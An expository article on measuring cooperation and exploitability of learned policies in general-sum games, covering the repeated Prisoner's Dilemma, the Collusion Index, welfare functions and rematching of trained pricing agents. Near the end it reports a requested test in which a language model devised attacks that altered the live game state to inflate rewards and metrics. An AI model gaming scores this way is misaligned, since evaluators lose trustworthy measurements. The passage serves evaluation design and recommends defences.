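# Measuring cooperation and exploitability of learned policies in general-sum games

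## The games, the policies and what has to be measured

In a general-sum game, the players' payoffs need not add up to a constant, so both can gain or both can lose. Two shops that sell similar goods play such a game whenever they set their prices. If both keep prices high, both earn well. If only one cuts its prices, it takes customers from the other, and if both cut prices, both earn little. Chess programs can be ranked by how often they win, because one side's win is the other's loss, but the shops cannot be ranked so simply.

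Machine learning now produces the policies used in many situations of this kind. Firms let algorithms set prices and place bids, and researchers use reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) to train agents in games where the agents' interests partly conflict. Anyone evaluating such an agent wants to know whether it cooperates and whether an opponent can exploit it. "Cooperation" is a technical term here and doesn't imply that the behavior is good. Between two sellers, it means high prices at the buyers' expense, which economists call collusion.

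### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and repeated

The simplest game with this structure is the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker added the story of the two prisoners. Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each receives the reward R = 3. If both defect, each receives the punishment P = 1. If only one defects, the defector receives the temptation T = 5 and the cooperator receives the sucker's payoff S = 0. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these four numbers in the 1980s, and they are the running example from here on.

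Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the single round, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026), a study of pricing algorithms, uses the equilibrium of the stage game, the single round that the players repeat, as its benchmark for competitive play. By that benchmark, the competitive payoff in the standing example is 1 each per round. The joint maximum is 3 each, because 2R = 6 exceeds T + S = 5, so taking turns defecting would average only 2.5 each.

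Repetition changes the reasoning because a player can now respond to a defection in later rounds. If the players knew which round was last, both would defect in it, hence also in the round before it, and so on back to the start. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ, here 0.95, which makes a payoff count for 95% as much as the same payoff one round earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it makes little mathematical difference if γ is instead read as the probability that the game continues for another round. A payoff of x in every round is then worth x / (1 − 0.95) = 20x, so permanent mutual cooperation is worth 60 to each player and permanent mutual defection 20.

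### States, policies and values

A policy is a rule that maps what a player has observed to a probability for each action. What a player has observed is, for present purposes, the state: the two actions of the last round. The Prisoner's Dilemma has four states, CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own action written first. The value of a policy π₁ against a policy π₂ is the expected discounted sum of payoffs that π₁ earns from a given start state s. Luo and colleagues count the start state's own payoff in it, and the text follows them:

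$$V^{\pi_1|\pi_2}(s) = r_1(s) + \gamma \sum_{a_1}\sum_{a_2} \pi_1(s,a_1)\,\pi_2(s,a_2)\,V^{\pi_1|\pi_2}(a_1,a_2)$$

Here r₁(s) is player 1's payoff in state s, and π₁(s, a₁) is the probability that π₁ picks action a₁ after s. The double sum adds the values of the four possible next rounds, each weighted by its probability and discounted once. The start state is given, so its payoff adds the same amount to the value of every reply. This changes the values but not which reply is best. For example, a player who always cooperates against one who always defects has a value of 3 when the start state is CC, all of it from the start state's payoff.

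If the policy under study looks back only one round, little is lost by restricting its opponents to one round as well. William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that such a policy's long-run payoff against any opponent, however long the opponent's memory, equals its payoff against some opponent that also remembers only one round. *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies* (2013) uses this result to justify the same restriction. Restricting the policy under study to one round, however, excludes a great many policies. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020) counts 16 deterministic policies that look back one round, 65,536 that look back two, and about 1.84 × 10¹⁹ that look back three.

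Five of the sixteen are enough for most of what follows. The table gives the probability with which each cooperates after each state.

| Policy | after CC | after CD | after DC | after DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grim | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tit-for-tat copies the opponent's last action. It won both of the tournaments that made the repeated game famous, in which Axelrod matched programs sent in by other researchers against each other. Tournament versions open with cooperation. Here the start state replaces the opening move, so tit-for-tat cooperates from CC and defects from DD. Two copies that start from DD therefore defect for ever and earn 20 each.

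Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last action after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after 1 or 0. Two copies that start from DD cooperate from the next round on and earn 1 + 0.95 × 60 = 58 each. The paper that brought the policy to prominence, *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993), credits it with correcting occasional mistakes and exploiting unconditional cooperators. After one stray defection, two copies of win-stay lose-shift both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation, while two copies of tit-for-tat take turns defecting forever. Against a player who always cooperates, a stray defection earns win-stay lose-shift a payoff of 5, which counts as a win, so it keeps defecting.

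Grim cooperates only after a round of mutual cooperation (CC). Once either player defects, Grim defects in the next round, and its own defection prevents any return to CC. Grim therefore needs to remember only one round to punish a defection permanently.

### Best responses, equilibria and the folk theorem

A best response to a fixed policy is a policy that earns the highest possible value against it. Against always-cooperate, the best response is to defect in every round, which earns 3 + 0.95 × 100 = 98 starting from CC. Against tit-for-tat from the same start, steady cooperation is a best response. It earns 60, and no policy earns more; defecting every other round earns about 51.72, and steady defection earns 25.80. Two policies form a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game when each is a best response to the other.

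The start state matters here too. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, distinguish between a best response from one start state, which has to be optimal only along the play that follows, and a "perfect" best response, which has to be optimal from every state. They also write that two tit-for-tat players are not in equilibrium, because the best response to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the pair as a Nash equilibrium. This is correct from a cooperative start, where a copy of tit-for-tat also earns the maximum of 60 and is therefore one of several best responses. The objection holds only from states off the path of play, such as CD, where a copy of tit-for-tat would retaliate and earn about 48.72, while always cooperating would earn 57.

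Which last-round policies can hold cooperation in place? *What You Gotta Know to Play Good in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2015) answers this for long-run average payoffs. Take a policy that always cooperates after CC, and write p with a subscript for its probability of cooperating after each other state. Leaving aside the policy that merely repeats its own last action, no opponent can earn more than R on average against it exactly when

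$$\frac{T-R}{R-S}\,p_{DC} \le 1-p_{CD} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{T-R}{R-P}\,p_{DD} \le 1-p_{CD}.$$

With the standing payoffs, the two fractions are 2/3 and 1. Tit-for-tat and Grim pass both inequalities comfortably. Always-cooperate fails the first, since 2/3 is not below 0. Win-stay lose-shift is exactly at the boundary of the second. A permanent defector alternately earns 5 and 1 against it, an average of 3, which is the same as from cooperating. With discounting, the defector does better because the 5 comes first, so from CC it earns about 60.97 instead of 60. Two win-stay lose-shift players are therefore not quite in equilibrium in the standing game, although they cooperate perfectly with each other. Policies that remember more rounds can pass an analogous test. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) characterises those that react to the opponent's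 last several actions, never defect first and sustain full cooperation as a Nash equilibrium.

An equilibrium can sustain outcomes other than cooperation. Game theorists knew in the 1950s that repeated games have many equilibria, before anyone had published a proof, so the result is called the folk theorem. If the players are patient enough, almost any pair of average payoffs that the game can produce can occur in equilibrium, provided that each player gets more than the other could hold it down to. In the standing game that floor is 1, since a player who always defects never gets less. The proof rests on threats like Grim's. A player who breaks off cooperation against Grim gains 2 once and then loses 2 in every later round, a loss worth 38 at a discount factor of 0.95. The threat works at any discount factor of at least 0.5. The same kind of threat can also sustain unequal payoffs. If one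 player always cooperates and the other defects in every fourth round, they average 2.25 and 3.5, and neither has reason to depart from this pattern if any departure leads to permanent defection.

Equilibrium theory does not tell an evaluator what two trained agents will do, so their policies have to be measured. The agents may settle at payoffs of 1 each, 3 each or something unequal, and all of these can be equilibria. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that giving agents memory makes conditional cooperation possible but does not remove the equilibria in which everybody defects. They show that in the Prisoner's Dilemma with one round of memory, learning can be drawn to these equilibria more strongly than to cooperative ones. Learned cooperation also need not work the way the proof does. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of credible threats (threats that a rational player would carry out)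 among their trained pairs of pricing policies, although many of the pairs colluded.

### Why one score is not enough

The obvious measurement is the value a policy earns when it plays a copy of itself. Starting from CC, always-cooperate and tit-for-tat both earn 60, the most any policy can earn against its copy.

When a permanent defector replaces the copy, always-cooperate's score drops from 60 to 3 and the defector earns 98. Tit-for-tat loses one round and then defects as well. It ends with 21.05 and the defector with 25.80, which is 34.20 less than the defector would have earned by cooperating. A payoff-maximizing opponent will therefore defect against always-cooperate and cooperate with tit-for-tat. Self-play does not reveal this difference, because both policies score 60 with a copy. Win-stay lose-shift also scores 60 with its copy but falls to about 12.26 against the defector.

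Scoring by safety alone fails in the other direction. Always-defect never earns less than its opponent in any round, so it has no flaw by that standard. When it plays its own copy starting from CC, it earns 22, of which 3 comes from the start state.

Tournaments average a policy's score over many opponents, so the result depends on the mix of partners and adversaries that enter or that the organiser chooses. In a rerun of Axelrod's tournament about twenty years later, tit-for-tat finished fourteenth of fifty, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the winner's success to its designer's correct guess that few unconditional cooperators would take part. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well across the different settings.

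Murase and Baek give reason to doubt that a single number could measure both cooperation and resistance to exploitation in practice. They call a policy efficient if two copies of it sustain mutual cooperation even when players occasionally make a wrong move by accident, and defensible if no opponent ever earns more than it does in the long run. Tit-for-tat has both properties if there are no accidents. When accidents can happen, no policy that looks back one round has both, and of the 65,536 possible policies that look back two rounds, 7,639 are efficient, 2,144 are defensible and 8 are both. Training does not pick from these policies at random, so the counts are weak evidence of how often a learned policy will have both properties. But Luo and colleagues found the same split in trained policies. Pricing policies that they trained with UCB, an algorithm that favours actions whose payoff is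 still uncertain, colluded with their training partners but were often exploitable by a best response. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state, could produce policies that colluded even with their best responders.

An evaluator therefore has to find out how well each policy does with partners, which Luo and colleagues measure as paired cooperativeness. The evaluator also has to find out what an adversary who knows the policy and replies as profitably as possible can do to it, which they measure as cooperative robustness.

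## Choose the scale on which cooperation is judged

An evaluator can judge how well a policy does with its partners by counting how often it cooperates or by measuring what the players earn. Counting is a natural choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where one of the two actions is named "cooperate". The two scales can give very different results. An evaluator who uses earnings must also choose how to combine several players' earnings into one score.

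### Counting actions and measuring payoffs

Two players who cooperate on half of all their moves could be following any of several patterns, with different payoffs. They may take turns defecting, one in odd rounds and the other in even rounds, so that each averages 2.5. They may alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so that each averages 2. Or one may always cooperate while the other always defects, for averages of 0 and 5. Counting each player's cooperation separately would identify the third pattern but would not distinguish the first two.

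Payoffs can mislead because they depend on the partner as much as on the policy. Against a permanent defector, tit-for-tat and always-defect both average 1 in the long run, although tit-for-tat would have cooperated with a willing partner. The record of actions shows the difference, since only tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round when play starts from CC.

In games with long action sequences, there is often no single action to count as cooperation or defection. In Cleanup, for example, several agents move around a grid and earn rewards by picking apples, which grow only while the agents keep a nearby river free of pollution. A step to the left is neither cooperation nor defection, since it may lead to the river or to an apple. Even cleaning is wasted effort if enough other agents are already doing it.

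Researchers have therefore invented measures for particular games. In *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) list the amount of waste cleared in Cleanup, the share of coins of an agent's own colour that it collects in another game, and the frequency of gifts in games where agents can give rewards away. These measures depend on a prior judgment of what cooperation looks like in each game, and they don't carry over to other games. All the methods Du and colleagues reviewed for mixed-motive games treated the group's total reward as important. Beyond that, they found "little consensus on how to measure cooperativeness" and called for measures that apply across games.

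### The Collusion Index

A raw payoff means little without knowing what the game has to offer. Luo and colleagues therefore rescale it with the Collusion Index, which they take from earlier work on pricing algorithms:

$$\text{CoI} = \frac{\bar r - \bar r^{N}}{\bar r^{M} - \bar r^{N}}$$

Here r̄ is the average payoff per player, r̄ᴺ is the average payoff in the Nash equilibrium of the stage game, and r̄ᴹ is the average payoff when the players maximize their joint profit, as a monopolist who owned both firms would. In the paper's pricing game, r̄ᴺ is 0.22 and r̄ᴹ is 0.34. Two sellers who average 0.28 earn 0.06 more than the Nash payoff, which is half of the 0.12 difference between the benchmarks, so they score 50%. A negative score means the players earn less than they would in the Nash equilibrium.

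The benchmarks have to be recalculated for each game. If both sellers' unit costs fall from 1 to 0.8, the benchmarks become 0.24 and 0.41, and the same average of 0.28 gives a score of only about 24%.

Because the index uses an average, it does not show how the players split the total payoff. Sellers who earn 0.28 each score 50%, and so do sellers who earn 0.30 and 0.26. Luo and colleagues report both pairs of payoffs in the same table. The split is more extreme in the standing Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player who always cooperates with a permanent defector earns nothing, yet the pair averages 2.5 and scores 75%.

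The average also leaves out the buyers, who aren't players in the pricing game. A regulator would want the two policies to score low, while their owners want them to score high. To include the buyers, the evaluator would have to add their gains and losses to the total, and a different outcome would then be the joint maximum.

### The sum, the minimum and the product

A welfare function turns the players' payoffs into a single number for the group. The Collusion Index rescales the sum of the payoffs. Two common alternatives are the smallest payoff and the product of the payoffs. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) shows how these functions can rank outcomes differently in an asymmetric version of the game Bach or Stravinsky. Two players want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. If both choose Bach, they earn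 4 and 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they earn 2 each. If they choose differently, neither earns anything.

Bach has the higher sum of payoffs, 5 against 4, but Stravinsky has the higher minimum, 2 against 1. The product is 4 for both concerts. If the players toss a fair coin to choose the concert, their expected payoffs are 3 and 1.5, and the product of these is 4.5, the highest for any mixture of the two concerts. Both players have to see the same coin. If each tossed a separate coin, they would end up at different concerts half the time, and their expected payoffs would be only 1.5 and 0.75.

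Each of these three solutions is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off. But a Pareto-optimal outcome can be unreasonable. Stastny and colleagues describe a game whose two equilibria have payoffs (15, 10) and (1, 11). The outcome (1, 11) is Pareto-optimal because the first player can't get more without lowering the second player's payoff, but no welfare function that treats the players alike would select it.

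The sum and the minimum also depend on the units of each player's payoffs. If we multiply the second player's payoffs by ten, the outcomes become (4, 10) for Bach and (2, 20) for Stravinsky. Stravinsky now has the higher sum and Bach the higher minimum, which reverses the earlier result. The fair coin still has the highest product. This matters for learned policies because a designer chooses each agent's reward scale and could just as well have chosen another.

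The product needs a zero point instead, usually the disagreement value, which is what a player gets if cooperation fails. It is 0 for both concertgoers and 1 for each player in the standing Prisoner's Dilemma. Subtracting it can considerably change how fair an outcome looks. When one of the sellers studied by Luo and colleagues has a unit cost of 1 and the other 0.8, the joint maximum raises the high-cost seller's payoff from 0.17 under competition to 0.30, and the other's from 0.31 to 0.44. Each gains 0.13, although the payoffs of 0.30 and 0.44 alone make this look like a poor deal for the high-cost seller.

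The table shows the running example on the different scales. Payoffs are long-run averages per round, and the last column is the product of the two players' gains over their disagreement value of 1.

| Pattern of play | Cooperative moves | Payoffs | Collusion Index | Minimum | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 100% | 3 and 3 | 100% | 3 | 4 |
| One always cooperates, the other defects every fourth round | 87.5% | 2.25 and 3.5 | 94% | 2.25 | 3.125 |
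| The players take turns defecting | 50% | 2.5 and 2.5 | 75% | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| One always cooperates, the other always defects | 50% | 0 and 5 | 75% | 0 | −4 |
| Both cooperate, then both defect, and so on | 50% | 2 and 2 | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| Both always defect | 0% | 1 and 1 | 0% | 1 | 0 |

Mutual cooperation ranks first on every scale, but the order of the other outcomes depends on the scale. Taking turns scores higher than the pattern with a defection every fourth round on the minimum, but lower on the Collusion Index and the product. Total exploitation ties with taking turns on the Collusion Index but ranks last on both the minimum and the product. The product is safe to use only where both players gain, since two losses also multiply to a positive number. Reporting the two payoffs next to any index lets readers apply the standard they prefer.

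### Policies trained to different standards

The choice of welfare function affects how cooperation is scored, but it can also cause cooperation to fail if two designers train their agents to maximize different welfare functions and those agents interact. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement and tested its effects in four games.

Two of the games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, have a single obvious cooperative outcome. In the Coin Game, two agents on a grid earn 1 for any coin they pick up and lose 2 whenever the other agent takes a coin of their colour. The other two games are bargaining problems, which have several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the players rank differently. They are the repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky game and a new version of the Coin Game with two kinds of coin. The agents can collect a "cooperation" coin only by stepping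 on it together, and one of them benefits more from it. An agent can collect a "disagreement" coin by itself if the coin is its own colour.

The researchers trained agents with two methods. The first, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), accounts for how the agent's policy will affect its opponent's next learning step and has no explicit welfare function. The second, a variant of approximate Markov tit-for-tat, learns a cooperative policy that maximizes either the sum of the rewards or that sum minus a penalty for inequality, and it punishes partners who depart from that policy. The researchers then paired each policy with its training partner and with separately trained policies that had either the same welfare function or a different one.

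Grading all these pairs by one welfare function would have favoured the policies trained on it. The researchers therefore graded each pair by every welfare function in use and kept the best grade:

$$\text{score}(\pi) = \max_{w \in W} \frac{w(\pi) - w(\pi^{d})}{\max_{\pi'} w(\pi') - w(\pi^{d})}$$

Here π is a pair of policies, W is the set of welfare functions, and πᵈ is a pair that fails to cooperate. If W contained the sum and the minimum, each concert would score 1 and a missed meeting would score 0. The fair coin would score 0.9, because its sum of 4.5 is 90% of the highest possible sum.

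In the two games with an obvious cooperative outcome, separately trained policies typically cooperated with each other. In the bargaining problems, their scores dropped a little when they shared a welfare function and steeply when they did not. Policies for Bach or Stravinsky, including those trained with LOLA, did well with their training partners but badly with policies from other training runs, because different runs had settled on different concerts. Temptation to defect can't explain these failures, since neither player gains when they choose different concerts.

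Stastny and colleagues give exact scores for the tit-for-tat variant in the new version of the Coin Game. Two strangers scored 0.82 if both maximized the sum and 0.95 if both penalized inequality. Mixed pairs scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player had which welfare function. The 0.12 probably comes from pairs in which the player that gains less from the cooperation coins penalizes inequality. That player sometimes takes a disagreement coin to even out the payoffs, and its partner, which maximizes the sum, treats this as defection and punishes it. With the welfare functions swapped, the disadvantaged player doesn't take disagreement coins, and its partner would tolerate it if it did.

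The researchers then built agents, which they call norm-adaptive, that had both welfare functions available. When its partner departs from the expected play, such an agent first checks whether the partner is following the other welfare function. If so, the agent again picks one of its welfare functions at random. It punishes only departures that it still takes for defection. The pairing that had scored 0.12 scored 0.69 when one of the two agents was made adaptive and 0.91 when the other was made adaptive instead.

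These results come from favourable conditions. The researchers tuned the training for good results in self-play, and in Bach or Stravinsky they discarded runs in which a policy trained on the sum had learned the equal outcome instead. They also wrote the welfare functions by hand, so an adaptive agent had only two to choose from. The experiments are good evidence that incompatible standards can wreck cooperation between otherwise capable policies, but little evidence of how often agents from different developers would have such standards.

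An adaptive agent that accepts either welfare function ends up following its partner's whenever the partner accepts only one, which can lower the agent's own payoff. In Bach or Stravinsky, a flexible second player whose partner insists on Bach earns 1 instead of 2. The score above stays at 1 because Bach maximizes the sum of payoffs, so the loss is visible only in the individual payoffs.

Stastny and colleagues argue that this trade-off between exploitability and robust cooperation is fundamental. Suppose player 1's policy comes from an equilibrium in which both players go to Bach, and player 2's comes from one in which both go to Stravinsky. Player 1 earns 2 in the Stravinsky equilibrium and can't gain by deviating from it, so no policy earns player 1 more than 2 against player 2's policy. By the same reasoning, player 2 can't earn more than 1 against player 1's policy. Their payoffs are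 therefore at most (2, 1), which leaves one player worse off than if both had gone to the same concert, whichever it was, and the other no better off. Player 1 could avoid this by going along with whatever player 2 insists on, but then player 2 does best by always insisting on Stravinsky, and they never go to Bach.

The paper states this ceiling for any two policies from different equilibria, but the argument supports it only when each policy comes from the equilibrium its owner prefers, as in this example. The harm is also milder than the harm a permanent defector does to an unconditional cooperator. A second player who gives in to Bach still earns 1, but would earn nothing by holding out against a partner who won't switch.

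### Groups and longer games

With more than two agents and a changing environment, even a full list of payoffs can be hard to interpret. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, argued that no single number can adequately track such a system, and proposed four. They studied a game in which agents collect apples from a shared area. Apples grow back faster when more uncollected apples are nearby, and they never grow back in a spot that the agents have picked clean. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps. For N agents and an episode of T steps, the four measures are

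$$U = \frac{\sum_i R_i}{T}, \qquad E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2N \sum_i R_i}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i t_i, \qquad P = N - \frac{\sum_i b_i}{T}$$

each averaged over episodes. Efficiency (U) is the group's total reward per step, where Rᵢ is the reward that agent i collects in the episode. Equality (E) is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. Sustainability (S) averages tᵢ, the mean step at which agent i collects its rewards, so it is higher when the apples last. Peace (P) is the average number of agents in play, where bᵢ is the number of steps that agent i spends removed from the game.

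The lowest possible equality depends on group size. If one agent takes everything, equality is 0.5 with two agents and 0.1 with ten, so the figures aren't comparable across groups of different sizes.

Perolat and colleagues tracked the four measures through training. At first the agents moved at random and did well because apples stayed plentiful. The beam brought them no benefit, so they learned not to use it, and peace rose. After about 900 episodes they harvested so effectively that they stripped the area bare. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. After about 1,500 episodes the agents began using the beam to remove one another and keep scarce apples for themselves. Peace then declined steadily, while efficiency and sustainability recovered and ended slightly above their original levels. With fewer agents in play at any moment,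 the apples had time to grow back. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents learned much less sustainable behavior.

Attacks became more frequent just as the group stopped destroying its food supply, so someone who only counted attacks would mistakenly conclude that cooperation was collapsing. The agents attacked each other for their own benefit, and the group's recovery was a side effect, so the rise in total reward is not a sign of restraint.

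An evaluator can separate restraint from side effects by comparing what an agent brought about with what a self-interested agent would have brought about in similar circumstances. *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning* (Barnett, Wantlin and Adams, 2026) defines cooperation by this comparison, which accounts for the other agents' behavior and covers a time span and area that the evaluator specifies. The evaluator computes it by reducing the game to a single-agent decision problem and solving that.

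In the standing example, suppose a player cooperates in every round, starting from CC. Under this kind of comparison, its cooperation counts for a great deal if the partner also cooperates unconditionally, because the partner earns 60 instead of the 3 that a selfish player would have left it. The same cooperation counts for nothing if the partner plays tit-for-tat. Steady cooperation is a best response to tit-for-tat, so the partner would have earned 60 from a selfish player too.

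This is useful for learning what an agent will give up for others. It is less useful for finding cooperation that lasts, because cooperation is hardest to undermine when it is also in each player's own interest. The time horizon matters too. In Cleanup, an agent gives up apples while it cleans the river, and the others benefit later, so a short horizon would include the sacrifice but not the later benefit.

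### When the score itself becomes a target

Group metrics can also guide policy design. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, had language models write programs to control ten agents in a version of Cleanup where an agent loses 1 point each time it uses the cleaning beam. All ten agents ran the same program, which the model revised three times in response to feedback. The feedback was either the average reward alone or the average reward plus efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. In both conditions, the model was told to maximize reward. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, average efficiency was 2.75 with the extra metrics and 1.79 without them. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was 1.37 with them and 1.14 without.

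Gallego explains the difference by noting that too few cleaners or too many can produce the same low reward. Low sustainability points to too few, while low equality points to too many, because the cleaners then bear costs while others harvest. Consistent with this explanation, the metrics made almost no difference in Gathering, an apple-picking game without a river to clean. But there were only three runs per condition and the ranges overlapped, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Equality was also erratic in Cleanup because its formula divides by the group's total reward, which costs can bring close to zero. One result was as low as −15.9.

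In a separate test, Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways to cheat. It produced five attacks, all exploiting the programs' ability to change the live game's state as well as read it. One attack made apples appear at every step. One agent ran this attack while the other nine walked to the nearest apple and never cleaned. The cheating agent's reward rose from 17 to 999. Efficiency reached 5.99 and sustainability 500.5, compared with averages of 2.75 and 432.6 for the best ordinary programs in Cleanup. The other agents also gained, receiving about 555 points each, a figure inferred from the total.

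Gallego found no evidence of cheating in runs where nobody had asked for it. The attack still exposes a gap that no choice of welfare function would close, because the scoring counted the apples as real and everyone had more of them. To catch this kind of manipulation, an evaluator has to protect the game itself, for example by giving policies read-only access and checking that nothing except the game's own rules has changed its state.

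## Pair the policy with partners: copies, training partners, strangers and probes

In a general-sum game, a policy's payoff is defined only for a given partner. The evaluator can pair the policy with a copy of itself, its training partner, a policy from a separate training run, or a probe such as a policy that always defects. The results can differ so much that a score means little unless the evaluator also reports the partner and the starting state.

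### Paired cooperativeness

Luo and colleagues summarize a pairing by letting the two policies play from every possible start state and averaging each player's value. They call the resulting pair of numbers paired cooperativeness (PC):

$$\text{PC}(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\left(\bar V^{\pi_1|\pi_2},\ \bar V^{\pi_2|\pi_1}\right),\qquad \bar V^{\pi_1|\pi_2}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s\in\mathcal S}V^{\pi_1|\pi_2}(s)$$

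Here 𝒮 is the set of states and |𝒮| is the number of states, which is four in the standing Prisoner's Dilemma. The table gives the first-named policy's value from each start state, followed by the average. Each state is written with that policy's own action first.

| Pairing | from CC | from CD | from DC | from DD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate, with a copy | 60 | 57 | 62 | 58 | 59.25 |
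| Win-stay lose-shift, with a copy | 60 | 55.1 | 60.1 | 58 | 58.3 |
| Tit-for-tat, with a copy | 60 | 48.7 | 51.3 | 20 | 45 |
| Grim, with a copy | 60 | 19 | 24 | 20 | 30.75 |
| Always defect, with a copy | 22 | 19 | 24 | 20 | 21.25 |
| Tit-for-tat, with always-cooperate | 60 | 58.9 | 62 | 59.9 | 60.2 |
| Always-cooperate, with tit-for-tat | 60 | 57 | 59.15 | 55.15 | 57.8 |

Starting from CC, four of the five policies earn 60 with a copy of themselves. Their averages differ because the other start states test whether a pair can return to cooperation. Two copies of win-stay lose-shift always return within two rounds. Two copies of tit-for-tat average only (60 + 48.7 + 51.3 + 20) / 4 = 45 because they never return. Grim's average is even lower, since any start other than CC leads to permanent defection.

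Tit-for-tat recovers with a more forgiving partner. Paired with always-cooperate, it retaliates at most once for a defection in the start state and cooperates from then on. That retaliation gives it a slightly higher score, 60.2 against 57.8.

A value of 45 is hard to judge by itself, but it can be rescaled in the style of the Collusion Index, with permanent mutual defection (an average of 21.25) as 0% and permanent mutual cooperation (59.25) as 100%. On this scale, tit-for-tat with its copy scores 62.5%, and win-stay lose-shift with its copy scores 97.5%.

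### Which start states to use

Averaging over all states with equal weight means the evaluator doesn't have to guess where play will begin. It also keeps a pair from scoring well merely because training left it in a favourable state. But equal weighting is still a choice that can affect the score. With 15 prices for each of two sellers, there are 225 start states, and a trained pair may visit only a few of them once it has settled. Adding more very low prices to the menu would add many start states with a price war, which could change the average even if neither seller ever chose those prices.

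One reason to include unusual states is that accidents can lead to them. If two copies of tit-for-tat play for a long time and very rarely make a wrong move, they spend a quarter of their time cooperating, half taking turns defecting and a quarter both defecting. This averages 2.25 per round, or 45 in discounted terms, which matches their score from equally weighted start states only by coincidence. A single accident ends cooperation between two copies of Grim, and only two simultaneous accidents can restore it, so with very rare accidents they would average close to 1 per round, or 20 in discounted terms. Equal weights give them 30.75 because one start state in four is CC. An evaluator worried about accidents should therefore simulate them, and use the average over start states to measure recovery from an arbitrary disturbance.

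If the agents will begin from a known situation, such as the prices already in the market, the value from that state is the better forecast. The full row of values is more informative than any average. Tit-for-tat's average of 45 doesn't show that one start state gives 60 and another gives 20, and no start state gives 45.

### Training partners and strangers

Two policies that each cooperate with a copy can fail to cooperate with each other. Win-stay lose-shift averages 58.3 with its copy and tit-for-tat averages 45, but when they play each other, both average 45. If they start from CC, they keep cooperating. From any other start, they repeat a cycle of three states in which each player earns 0, 1 and 5 once, an average of 2 per round. The cycle continues because tit-for-tat answers each defection with another, while win-stay lose-shift switches back to cooperation after mutual defection,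 when tit-for-tat is still defecting.

Policies that learn together are especially prone to such failures with strangers, since each adapts to one partner. Luo and colleagues tested this with 12 pairs of pricing policies trained by Q-learning with 15 price levels. They froze the policies and matched each with its training partner, its best response and randomly drawn policies from other training runs. They summed the payoffs over about 100 rounds and averaged the totals over 100 random seeds. Most random pairings earned less than the competitive payoff, although the policies could collude with their training partners.

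Policies trained to collude can do worse than competitors when their prices don't match. If one seller in this game charges the monopoly price of about 1.92 and its rival charges the competitive price of about 1.47, the demand formula gives them profits of about 0.12 and 0.37, respectively. The higher-priced seller earns less than the competitive payoff of 0.22, though the pair's average of 0.24 is slightly above it.

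Economists had already rematched pricing algorithms in this way, including Emilio Calvano and colleagues in the 2020 study that introduced the Collusion Index. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) built a formal framework around the distinction between training and testing. They trained Q-learning sellers together until neither seller's preferred price had changed for 100,000 rounds, then tested the policies against rivals from other training runs, sometimes with different game parameters as well. Collusion consistently broke down, and the sellers played close to the stage game's Nash equilibrium, most clearly when the training and test games were nearly the same.

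A near-competitive outcome differs from the losses Luo and colleagues report, but the two findings may be compatible because a pair's average can stay near the competitive level while one seller falls far below it. The studies also used different price menus and learning settings. Most importantly for an evaluator, both studies show that collusion in training is poor evidence of collusion with an unfamiliar rival.

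The breakdown may not last if the sellers keep learning. Summarizing the earlier rematching studies, Luo and colleagues write that collusion can return after roughly 40,000 rounds. That would be about 14 months at one price change every 15 minutes, the interval they take from Amazon's pricing tool. Eschenbaum and colleagues considered such a long adjustment unlikely to be feasible in a real market.

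They also found that, for some settings of the game, collusion survives a change of partner if each seller can react only to its own last price, not its rival's. This restriction limits how closely a policy can adapt to one rival's habits. It also prevents the seller from punishing a rival that undercuts it, so a policy can pass the test with strangers and still be easy to exploit.

Rematching is informative only if it pairs policies that are strangers to each other. In their later experiments, Luo and colleagues redrew whenever two players would have received the same policy or the two halves of a jointly trained pair. Such pairs could exceed 80% on the Collusion Index with little or no further learning, so including even a few would have made collusion among strangers look more common than it was.

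### Joint-policy correlation

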